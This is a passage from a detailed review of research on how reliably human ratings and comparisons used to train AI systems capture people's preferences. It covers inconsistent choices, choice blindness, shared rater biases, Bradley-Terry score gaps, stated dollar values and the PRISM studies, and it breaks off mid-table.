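A more direct test is to give people the same choice several times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants took part in up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repeated choices harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

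On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split. Because the measure counts departures from each person's most frequent answer, someone who answered at random would score about 34 to 38 percent rather than 50. So most people were not answering at random, even on hard choices, but they changed their answers often enough that a single answer is an unreliable record of what someone thinks.

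A changed answer could be a slip or a change of mind. To separate the two, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then used each person's models to predict the same 10,000 new choices and measured how often the predictions from different sessions matched, beyond what chance would produce. A person whose answers vary but whose models give matching predictions is probably applying the same rule unreliably. Her rule may have changed if the predictions differ. They split people at the median on both answer consistency and prediction agreement, which gave four groups.

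| | Models agree more across sessions | Models agree less |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers vary less | 147 people | 49 people |
| Repeated answers vary more | 55 people | 153 people |

The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are the hardest to interpret. A model fitted to 60 careless answers will change from session to session even if the person's values don't, so this group would also include careless people. Predicting later choices gives better evidence of real change. For this group, models trained on one session made more errors as time went on in three of four tests. Constant carelessness would cause many errors from the beginning, but not a growing number. However, either growing boredom or a change of values could explain the increase.

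Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to know people's reasons.

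### Reasons for choices they did not make

Asking for reasons can also mislead, because people often justify choices they did not make. In a 2005 experiment, Swedish researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most people did not notice and explained the choice anyway, an effect called *choice blindness*. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the next screen presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They did not point out the swap in 91 percent of these 200 trials.

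One participant, given two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. When the screen showed her the other, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, she praised it as "specific and accurate."

This does not mean that 91 percent of ratings are meaningless. In an ordinary rating job, no one swaps the responses, and the developer records the choice before asking for reasons. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40 percent showed some sign of awareness and some justifications fit the response originally chosen. The pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. But the experiment suggests that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference, so developers can't rely on written reasons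 to tell good ratings from bad.

### Scores against comparisons

Developers can ask raters to score each response separately or to compare two directly. Someone with stable preferences should favor the same response either way. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of responses and found that they matched in only 41 percent of cases.

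Much of this mismatch came from ties. In 45 percent of cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14 percent of cases, which is about a third of the roughly 42 percent where both picked a winner.

But different people seem to have done the scoring and the comparing, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. When everyone made direct comparisons, one person agreed with the majority of three others 63 percent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one side called a tie. Counted the same way, the scores and comparisons also matched about 63 percent of the time. Switching from scores to comparisons may therefore have caused no more disagreement than switching to a different rater.

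A second experiment is better evidence that the method matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by a language model, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a request. Human judges then decided how often these picks beat the responses of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the judges scored responses separately, the increases were 4.3 and 5.0. With 553 requests, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the result is only suggestive. If it is right, a developer can change which system appears better by changing how judges report their opinions.

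### What raters think the system can do

Some answers change because raters make different assumptions about the AI. Suppose a self-driving car can take a slow, safe road or a shortcut along a cliff. The safe road is worth 0, a successful drive along the cliff is worth 10, and a crash is worth −10. If q is the chance that the car succeeds, the shortcut is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

which is above zero only if q is more than one half. Two raters who want exactly the same thing will therefore choose differently if one trusts the car's driving and the other doesn't. The usual training methods record their choices but not their beliefs about the car.

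*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with videos from a driving simulator. Before rating any clips, one group of people watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015).

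The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. The researchers also excluded many participants, leaving 46 per group, and used only answers that people said they were extremely confident about. The result is plausible but needs to be replicated. Doubts about what was achievable probably affected answers in the Kentucky horse-farm survey too.

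This kind of change doesn't imply weak preferences, since a sensible person should consider how well the car drives. It becomes a problem when the rater is wrong about the car. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs, using artificial raters who assumed it made random moves more or less often than it did. The trained agent generally did best when the assumption was close to the truth. When the agent often moved at random but the raters assumed it never did, it learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. The researchers suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them how its latest version behaves.

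### Does averaging solve the problem?

Defenders of current practice can reply that many comparisons have a clearly better answer, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, and that random mistakes cancel out over many ratings. The second point is correct for mistakes that really are random. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer response A, but a random tenth of all ratings record the opposite choice. Response A then receives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent, of the recorded ratings, so its lead is smaller but it is still ahead.

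Wu found much the same in training. He reversed random labels in a large set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained two small reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the original labels by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16 percent halved the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected responses, while the larger model's average difference halved at 33 percent.

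Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the clearest 30 percent did much less damage. He sees this as a warning, because raters are least sure about close pairs. But he reversed all the close labels, whereas unsure raters who guess would still be right about half the time, so his test is harsher than ordinary uncertainty.

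Averaging can't remove an error that raters share. Suppose a short, accurate answer deserves a score of 70 and a long, less accurate one deserves 60. Each rater's score for each answer includes a random error, typically about 20 points, and every rater also gives the long answer 15 extra points because length looks like effort. If e is a rater's random error, the scores are

short answer = 70 + e

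long answer = 60 + 15 + e

With n raters, the random part of each average shrinks to about 20/√n, but the 15 points stay the same. The table shows how often the short answer gets the higher average, assuming the random errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Number of raters | Short answer wins, random error only | Short answer wins, with 15 shared points for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
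| 10 | 87% | 29% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 4% |

Random errors average out as raters are added, so the right result becomes nearly certain. A bias that raters share doesn't average out, and if it favors the worse response by more than the real difference in quality, adding raters makes the wrong result nearly certain.

In PluriHarms, rewording a request sometimes changes individual ratings while barely changing the average, and sometimes changes both. For two differently worded questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. For the two reactor requests, 24 percent of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. More raters thought the first wording sounded worse, so hiring additional raters would not remove the difference.

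A developer can sometimes turn an error that raters share into a random one. In a classic study that Wu cites, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. If raters also favor one side of the screen, the developer can place the responses at random so that the bias helps each response equally often. Random placement won't correct a bias toward length or a confident tone, which are part of the response itself, and it won't help with raters' blind spots. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if most raters overlook certain forms of discrimination, an AI system trained on the majority's answers will very likely cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, who also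 tend to know more about it.

### Preferences, or judgments under a rule?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether paid raters report preferences at all. Developers usually tell raters to judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, or how well it follows instructions. A rater who does this is working much like a teacher marking essays. She may dislike a polite refusal and still mark it as the better response because the instructions say so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these *goodness-of-a-kind* judgments, meaning judgments of how good something is as an example of its kind. On this view, the ratings are examples of how people apply a standard, and developers who say they align AI with human preferences are teaching it that standard instead.

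Whether a developer gets a preference or a judgment depends on how the question is worded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI system that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but some of them might say no if asked whether such a system should exist, because that question also involves law and morality. The harm ratings in PluriHarms are a similar case. When Ghafouri and colleagues adapted its requests for their own small survey, they asked whether an accurate and helpful response would be harmful in the real world. That question is about consequences, so an answer can be wrong in a way that a preference for tea over coffee can't.

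Unstable ratings are still a problem under this argument, since a teacher who gives the same essay an A on Monday and a D on Thursday is applying the standard badly. But the argument changes what the developer should do about them. If raters disagree because they have different tastes, the developer might let each user have a different AI. If they disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the developer needs to write a clearer rule, and can then check ratings against examples that experts have agreed on. Experts can help raters apply the rule, but they can't determine whether people want it. The argument also fits ordinary users less well than paid raters, because someone choosing between two ChatGPT answers usually has no written standard to apply.

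## Does human feedback register how much is at stake?

A comparison records only which response is better, not how much better, even when the rater understands the rule and applies it without error. Contingent valuation surveys ask for an amount, even if the answers poorly reflect the size of the good being valued. Raters who care a great deal about the stakes can't express that in a comparison, so the form of the question can lead a reward model to ignore the stakes.

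### Two small wins against one large one

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice on one prompt, and model B has better spelling and style on the other two.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 100 |
| First question of style | B | 0.2 |
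| Second question of style | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two comparisons out of three, but model A is worth 100 and model B only 0.4.

This matters because training often can't make all three improvements at once, since an adjustment that improves some answers makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model by direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's overall fit to the raters' choices improved, but by the end it was worse than at the start on 27 percent of the prompts.

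They also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always pick the better model. Two developers might agree that model A is better on one prompt and model B on another, but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method would give both developers the same model, which would be the wrong choice for one of them. The proof covers comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could avoid this limit by asking people which of two improvements on different prompts matters more, or by weighting medical prompts more heavily, although the weights would be the developer's own judgment.

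### What the reward model learns

Run backwards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in scores that best fits a given share of votes. If p is the share of raters who choose the better response,

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The calculation uses nothing about the prompt except the split. A 90 to 10 split gives ln 9, or 2.20, and a 60 to 40 split gives ln 1.5, or 0.41.

| Difference between the responses | Split | Score gap |
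|---|---|---|
| A spelling mistake in a recipe | 90 to 10 | 2.20 |
| A dangerous dose that most raters recognize | 90 to 10 | 2.20 |
| A dangerous dose that few raters recognize | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |

A virtual driving experiment shows the same loss in real choices. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), 189 people had to steer toward either one person or a larger group. The last column below gives the formula's result for their choices.

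| Choice | Drivers who hit the larger group | Extra lives saved by hitting one | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 7 | 1 | 3.26 |
| One or four | 12 | 3 | 2.69 |
| One or six | 7 | 5 | 3.26 |

A reward model trained on these choices would assign equal value to saving one extra life and saving five. The drivers may have thought five lives mattered much more. But nearly all of them already agreed when only one extra life was at stake, so agreement could hardly rise when there were five.

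Score gaps measure strength of preference only if judgments are equally noisy on every prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the assumptions: every response has a fixed true value, each rater sees that value with some personal bias, and the differences between these biases always follow the same logistic curve. Under these assumptions, a larger difference in value produces a more lopsided vote, and a score gap of 2.20 represents a preference about five times as strong as a gap of 0.41.

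Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, show what happens when noise varies from prompt to prompt. If q is the amount of noise on a prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

We can infer from votes only the ratio of the true gap in value between two responses to the noise, q, in raters' judgments. Suppose correcting a spelling mistake is worth 1 and correcting a dose is worth 20. The spelling mistake is easy to see, so q is 0.25, the ratio is 4, and 98 percent of raters choose the better response. Few raters know the right dose, so q is 20, the ratio is 1, and 73 percent choose the better response. A reward model that assumes equal noise will learn gaps of 4 and 1, and so will value the spelling correction four times as much as the dose correction.

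The assumption is reasonable when raters compare many things of the same kind, such as summaries of similar news articles. It is least reasonable across the full range of chatbot requests, where some tasks are vague and others need expert knowledge. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per prompt, so there is usually no split to observe, and the reward model has to estimate one from similar prompts.

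Raters can disagree because of real differences between them as well as mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that comparisons can favor response A even when B has the higher expected reward. For example, A might omit an allergy warning that only one of ten users needs. If A is better by 1 for the other nine users and worse by 50 for that one, A wins 90 percent of the votes even though B is worth 41 more in total.

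### Asking how much better

Some developers let raters say whether a response is slightly or much better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged the same pairs of responses in two sessions. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences ought to be more stable, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

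Researchers still have to choose numbers to represent the labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, adapted from an earlier project that assigned them to responses labeled slightly better, better and much better. Khorasani and colleagues space the steps evenly by default, so the third step counts three times as much as the first instead of ten times. *ResponseRank* (2025) inferred the strength of a preference from how long raters took to decide, but this worked poorly on a dataset whose raters were answering other questions at the same time.

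Raters also compare only the two responses on the screen. They may judge one sonnet much better than another and one drug dose only slightly safer than another, even though the choice of dose matters more.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore had raters value improvements in dollars. They hired five undergraduates and freelancers at about $15 an hour. For each prompt, the rater ranked two responses and typed the most she would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse, though nobody actually paid. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments. For part of the data, raters instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. According to a caption, the dollar amounts came out of a fixed budget for all prompts, but the instructions had raters consider each improvement separately, and the conclusion lists a fixed budget as an idea for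 future work.

The answers seem to carry some information about importance. One of the high values, 6.34, was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, and one of the low values, 0.13, was for a more formal explanation of "nuclear family." Raters reported that naming a sum made each comparison take only about 6 to 10 percent longer.

To train on the sums, Whitfill and Slocum adjusted the model until the gap between two responses matched the stated amount w, by minimizing

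(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

They then compared this method with ordinary direct preference optimization in three experiments.

In the first, two imaginary models differed on only three prompts, so raters could judge each prompt and then say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, against 83 percent for training on comparisons. The difference rests on the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed. This is the best evidence that the amounts help, and it resembles an adding-up test because it checks whether values for the parts predict a choice between the whole models. But it checks only which model raters prefer, not by how much, and raters who had just put amounts on three improvements may have chosen a model by adding up their own figures.

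In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the strength of each preference, and training on these strengths produced a 50 percent higher average reward. The strengths were exact by design, so the result shows what perfect information could add, but it is weak evidence of what people can provide.

The third experiment used the human data to train a small language model. The table shows the share of held-out pairs on which each model favored the response people preferred, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4.

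| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, results are better on important pairs and worse on style. But the gains are modest, and their size depends on a training setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Under two other values of that setting, training on amounts raised the accuracy weighted by amount from 47 to 76 percent and from 23 to 28 percent.

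Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated sums do not follow the logistic curve that they think the Bradley-Terry formula requires. This argument is weak because the formula makes an assumption about the noise in judgments of a given pair, while their curve shows how the sums vary across thousands of different pairs.

### Would the amounts pass a scope test?

Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data, training on stated amounts always finds the preferred model. The proof assumes that these amounts equal true values, which economists have disputed since the Exxon Valdez oil spill. To defend using answers where no money changes hands, they cite the 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues, though its median supports them better than its mean. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This removes exaggeration that is the same for every item,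 but not exaggeration that grows with the amount, which is the pattern reported in the review.

They did not run a scope test. A suitable one would show two groups the same pair of responses about a medicine, then tell one group that the error in one response causes a rash and the other group that it can kill. Another version would vary how many people ask the question each year. The earlier evidence suggests that the sums would rise with the stakes, but by too little, as they did for the drinking-water risks in Herrin. Training on them would then give the gravest errors more weight than trivial ones, but still too little.

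A real fixed budget would create a different problem, because the amount a rater gives to one improvement would depend on what else is on the list. A rater with $100 to divide among three improvements might give $99 to the medical correction and 50 cents to each improvement in style. If the list instead held ten equally serious medical corrections, each would get $10, about nine-tenths less for the same correction. The value of rescue equipment fell in a similar way in Kahneman and Knetsch's survey. The parts of a budget always add up to $100, so passing an adding-up check would not show that the answers are consistent. Amounts from different lists could be compared only if the lists shared some items.

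The closest thing to a test of whether people adjust budgeted amounts to the number of lives at stake comes from research on self-driving cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) gave 267 people 100 points to divide among different programs for a car. People gave many points to a program that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people, and few to one that swerved into one pedestrian to save one. They did respond to the number saved, but this was an easy test, because swerving saves nine lives on balance in the first case and none in the second.

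### Two numbers in one picture

The largest study of this kind, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game to collect nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. To test whether numbers matter, the game set a group of characters against the same group plus one to four more. Sparing more lives was among the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and the young over the old.

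People clearly take account of numbers when they have to choose between two groups shown side by side, one of which contains everyone in the other plus somebody else. But a player only needs to notice which group is larger to make this choice. Her choice doesn't show how much worse her rating would be than another player's if she saw only a crash that killed five people and the other player saw only a crash that killed one.

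People find it hard to judge a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews experiments in which people judged options either separately or together, and notes that the feature they could assess only by comparison was almost always a quantity. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, people who saw a single charity gave 63 percent more on average to one with low overhead than to a more effective one. People who saw both gave three times as much to the more effective charity. Preferences do not always reverse completely. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated a classic experiment with two job candidates and found a clear difference when people rated them separately but none when they rated them together.

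Someone rating AI responses sees both responses to a prompt together, so she can compare their accuracy or length. But she sees each prompt by itself, and the stakes vary mainly between prompts. Comparing responses therefore helps her least in judging how much is at stake, which is what a developer most needs to know when two improvements conflict.

Side-by-side choices can also create preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's forced choices produced the apparent wish to value some lives more than others. This objection applies more to the results about age and status than to the preference for saving more people.

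Few experiments seem to vary the number of people affected or the probability of harm in questions about AI behavior, and the clearest examples all concern cars. In another study, Bonnefon and colleagues varied how many pedestrians a car could save by sacrificing its passenger, from 1 to 100. Approval of the sacrifice was 23 percent when it could save one pedestrian and rose to around 76 percent with larger numbers. The preference for sacrifice was already strong at five lives, so it had little room to grow between 10 and 100. The article does not state whether each person saw one number or several.

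Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, come closer to a proper scope test. They showed each of 1,807 Germans a single traffic scene and asked them to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles. A smaller distance meant a higher chance of a fatal collision with that vehicle. When the self-driving car was empty and the other two held different numbers of passengers, people placed it farther from the fuller one. According to the fitted line, raising the ratio of passengers from one-to-one to five-to-one moved the car by about 9 of the 99 possible steps. It is hard to say whether that is enough, because moving away from the middle also raised the total risk of a collision. Each person judged only one scene, but it included both passenger numbers, so people could compare them directly.

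People also respond to probabilities. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked 276 people to program a car that could hit either a wall or five pedestrians. The risk of serious injury was set separately for the driver and the pedestrians, at 10, 50 or 90 percent. People chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. But each person considered all nine combinations, so the changing percentages hinted that risk was supposed to matter, a hint that the mall shoppers who priced the dying birds did not have.

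Someone reading one chatbot conversation cannot see the part of the stakes that depends on how many other people get the same advice. *TASRA* (2023) gives the example of a bot that persuades someone to spend her lunch break in Central Park. She has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies of the bot persuade a million people, the park becomes unbearably crowded. A rater would probably approve the suggestion every time, and each approval would be correct for that one conversation. The rater isn't told how many people will get the suggestion, whereas respondents in an oil-spill survey are told how many birds will die.

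### Broad rules and the cases inside them

The same difficulty arises when developers ask the public to approve written principles. Suppose 90 percent of one group supports the rule "Do not give dangerous advice" and 90 percent of another supports "Do not recommend dangerous doses of medicine." The two rules get equal support, even though the first covers everything in the second and much more. An approval percentage, like the split between two responses, has a ceiling, and it measures how many people support a rule but not how much they value it. People may also picture the same frightening case when they read either rule, as judgment by prototype would predict. This is an inference from the survey evidence, and an experiment on AI principles could test it.

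Following the logic of the adding-up test, a researcher could tell one group that the developer has already adopted the broad rule, then ask how much they would value adding the narrow one. If the broad rule fully covers the case, the addition should be worth almost nothing. Strong support for the narrow rule could mean that people are expressing a feeling about medicine, or that they doubt an AI system would apply the broad rule correctly, which would be a sensible reason to spell out the case. The researcher would have to ask people why they supported the narrow rule to distinguish between these explanations.

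Embedding can distort a list of principles. If a list has one broad rule about privacy and eight narrow rules about medical safety, a developer who weights every approved rule equally will give medical safety eight times the weight of privacy. The public may not have wanted that ratio, which depends on how the drafters divided up the subject.

Approval rates for individual rules also don't show how people would resolve conflicts between them. If people overwhelmingly support both "Respect users' privacy" and "Prevent serious harm," a developer still doesn't know what an AI system should do when a user confides a plan to hurt someone. A survey about 20 principles yields only 20 approval rates, though 190 pairs of principles might conflict. Even a ranking of the principles would not settle every case, because most people would accept a small breach of privacy to prevent a death but not a large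 one to prevent a bruise.

The ethical rules for automated driving that a German commission proposed in 2017 show how a principle can conflict with people's judgments about cases. One rule puts human life above animal life, which agrees with players' choices in the Moral Machine game. Another forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age, but in the game young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Awad and colleagues warn that a government following this rule should expect a backlash when a self-driving car kills children in such a dilemma. The game did not ask players whether they approved of the German rule, so the conflict doesn't prove that anyone is inconsistent. Still, many people might endorse equal treatment as a principle and choose to save the child, and a developer who had asked only about the principle would not learn of the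 disagreement until after a crash.

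## Do people reward the AI behavior they say they want?

A developer can look for such disagreements by asking people what they want from AI in general, then having the same people rate its answers. The PRISM dataset, which Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent ratings, allows this comparison. Hannah Rose Kirk and others collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries.

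Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI language model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They also described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Each then held up to seven conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation.

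### Comparing answers to the same message

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, matched the sliders to the ratings for 1,396 of these people, who had scored 29,347 opening responses from 21 models. They used the seven priorities that participants also rated after each conversation. On average, people gave helpfulness 90, factual and informative answers 89, good writing 87, safety about 80, multiple viewpoints 76, creativity 70, and reflecting their own values 54. Because many people put several sliders near the top, Chen and colleagues mainly used relative priorities, meaning how far each attribute was above or below that person's average.

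They compared only responses that the same person had rated for the same message. A generous rater or an easy question raises all the scores in a conversation together, so neither can distort the comparison. In simplified form, their model is

rating = conversation average + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

where each feature is measured relative to the other responses in the conversation. The model and position effects allow for some models being better liked overall and for where a response appeared on the screen. There was a lot of variation to explain, since the best and worst responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

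The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between responses to the same message.

| Feature of the response | Did a slider cover it? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Complete, unrepetitive text | Yes, as good writing | +1.6 |
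| Words of caution | Yes, as safety | +0.1 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | No | −2.1 |

Model and position effects alone explained 19.5 percent of the variation within conversations. Adding text measures of the seven stated priorities raised this to 22.6 percent, and adding five features that no slider covered instead raised it to 23.1 percent. Adding both sets raised it to 25.6 percent.

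The preference for length is not necessarily a mistake. PRISM told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median response was 57 words, so a longer answer could easily contain something useful that a shorter one left out. People who prefer an 80-word answer to a 40-word one may not want the longer answer when the choice is between 400 and 800 words.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

To test whether people reward what they say they want, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each attribute depend on the person's stated priority:

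weight on attribute = β + γ × stated priority

If γ is above zero, people who care more about an attribute also reward it more. But the result depended on which measure was used for how factual or safe a response is.

The simplest measure of an attribute was a text feature chosen in advance, such as a count of figures and capitalized words for factual content, or a count of words like "risk" and "caution" for safety. The second combined all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' own judgments of the attribute. The third did not use the text and was instead the average judgment that other participants had given to responses from the same model. Chen and colleagues built the combined score and the model averages from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

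| Measure of the attribute | Average γ, tested alone | Average γ, all three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure chosen in advance | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combined text score | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's judgments of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Stated priorities seemed unrelated to ratings when the researchers used the text measures, but clearly matched them when they used other people's judgments. For example, people who prioritized safety gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found safe. A general preference for good models doesn't explain this match, because the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with judgments of a different attribute. The result for the combined score fell between those for the text measures and the judgments, but it is less certain.

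The text measures probably failed because most of them barely tracked what participants perceived. Figures and capitalized words had almost no relation to whether people found a response factual and informative, and words of caution had no relation to whether they found it safe. But they found longer responses more factual. Participants may therefore know what they want even if the responses they favor score no higher on these measures.

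A weak match between people's stated priorities and their ratings could mean that they don't know what they want, but it could also mean that the researcher measured something they never had in mind, or that they want different things in different conversations. In PRISM, refusals lowered a response's score less when the subject was controversial, and length raised it more, patterns that people can't express with a single slider.

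The better match is still modest. A γ of 0.85 is less than one rating point, on a scale where responses to the same message typically differed by 52. Averages over many people are also less noisy than a word count, which may explain part of their advantage. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher, a model with no information about the person was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the person's priorities, matched to other people's judgments, improved this by only 0.02 percentage points. The sliders give some accurate information about people, but hardly enough to help a developer choose between two answers.

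### When people ask for something concrete

Participants also wrote comments after each conversation. Using keyword rules, Chen and colleagues detected requests for shorter answers from 7 percent of participants and for longer answers from 24 percent. The more often someone asked for shorter rather than longer answers in other conversations, the less their ratings rewarded length. If someone had asked for shorter answers every time, their estimated weight on length would be about 6.2 points lower, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.6, but few people were that consistent. The pattern also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities on the seven sliders did not detectably predict how much their ratings rewarded length.

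No slider mentioned length, so the comparison does not show that written comments are better than sliders in general. More likely, a request predicts ratings when it names what varies between the responses. The rules used to flag requests were also crude. An independent coder found that about a quarter of their flags were wrong and that they had missed around four-fifths of the real requests.

People seem to differ in how much they like long answers, but a typical participant held only six conversations, too few to measure this for one person. Estimates from two random halves of a person's conversations had a correlation of just 0.02. The correlation was still only 0.04 in simulations where people had lasting differences as large as Chen and colleagues had estimated. Inconsistent results from a few conversations are therefore weak evidence that someone has no preference. Personal information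 of any kind raised prediction accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone likes raised it by 1.11.

Fiction seems a better place to look for personal taste. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 readers about their habits, favorite genres and the qualities they value, then had each reader choose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on a reader's earlier choices predicted new ones with 75.8 percent accuracy. The best model that used survey answers to tell readers apart was about 62 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

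The 75.8 percent is probably too high. In each test, the researchers scored the model on the same ten or so choices after each of ten rounds of training, and reported the best score. If the ten scores were independent, the best of them would average about 74 percent even if the model were guessing. Successive versions of a model resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller than that, but it could account for much of the gap. A simpler method without this selection predicted readers' choices from their earlier ones with about 62 percent accuracy, no better than the model with survey answers. That model had also learned from other readers' choices, so tastes that most readers share may explain some of its success.

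The passages were only 150 words long, too short to have much of a plot, so a reader who says she values a gripping plot may have had no chance to show it. When the survey covered qualities that the passages could show, readers' answers sometimes matched their choices. Nine readers who made similar choices all said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and they tended to choose suspenseful passages.

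### The same people two years later

Stated wishes could also fail to predict ratings because people change their minds. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025 and showed them what they had written about AI in 2023. Although the share who used AI every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent, 92 percent agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. This looks far steadier than the political opinions Converse studied, but the test was easier because participants only had to endorse their own words, whereas Converse's respondents had to answer from scratch.

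They then talked with four versions of a small open model without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, and another was trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third was trained on the ratings with an added component for each person. The fourth was given a written description of the participant. For half the participants, the description contained only facts such as age and employment. For the rest, it also summarized their wishes and past ratings.

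| Version | Share of first choices after the opening message | Average length of first response |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal component | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
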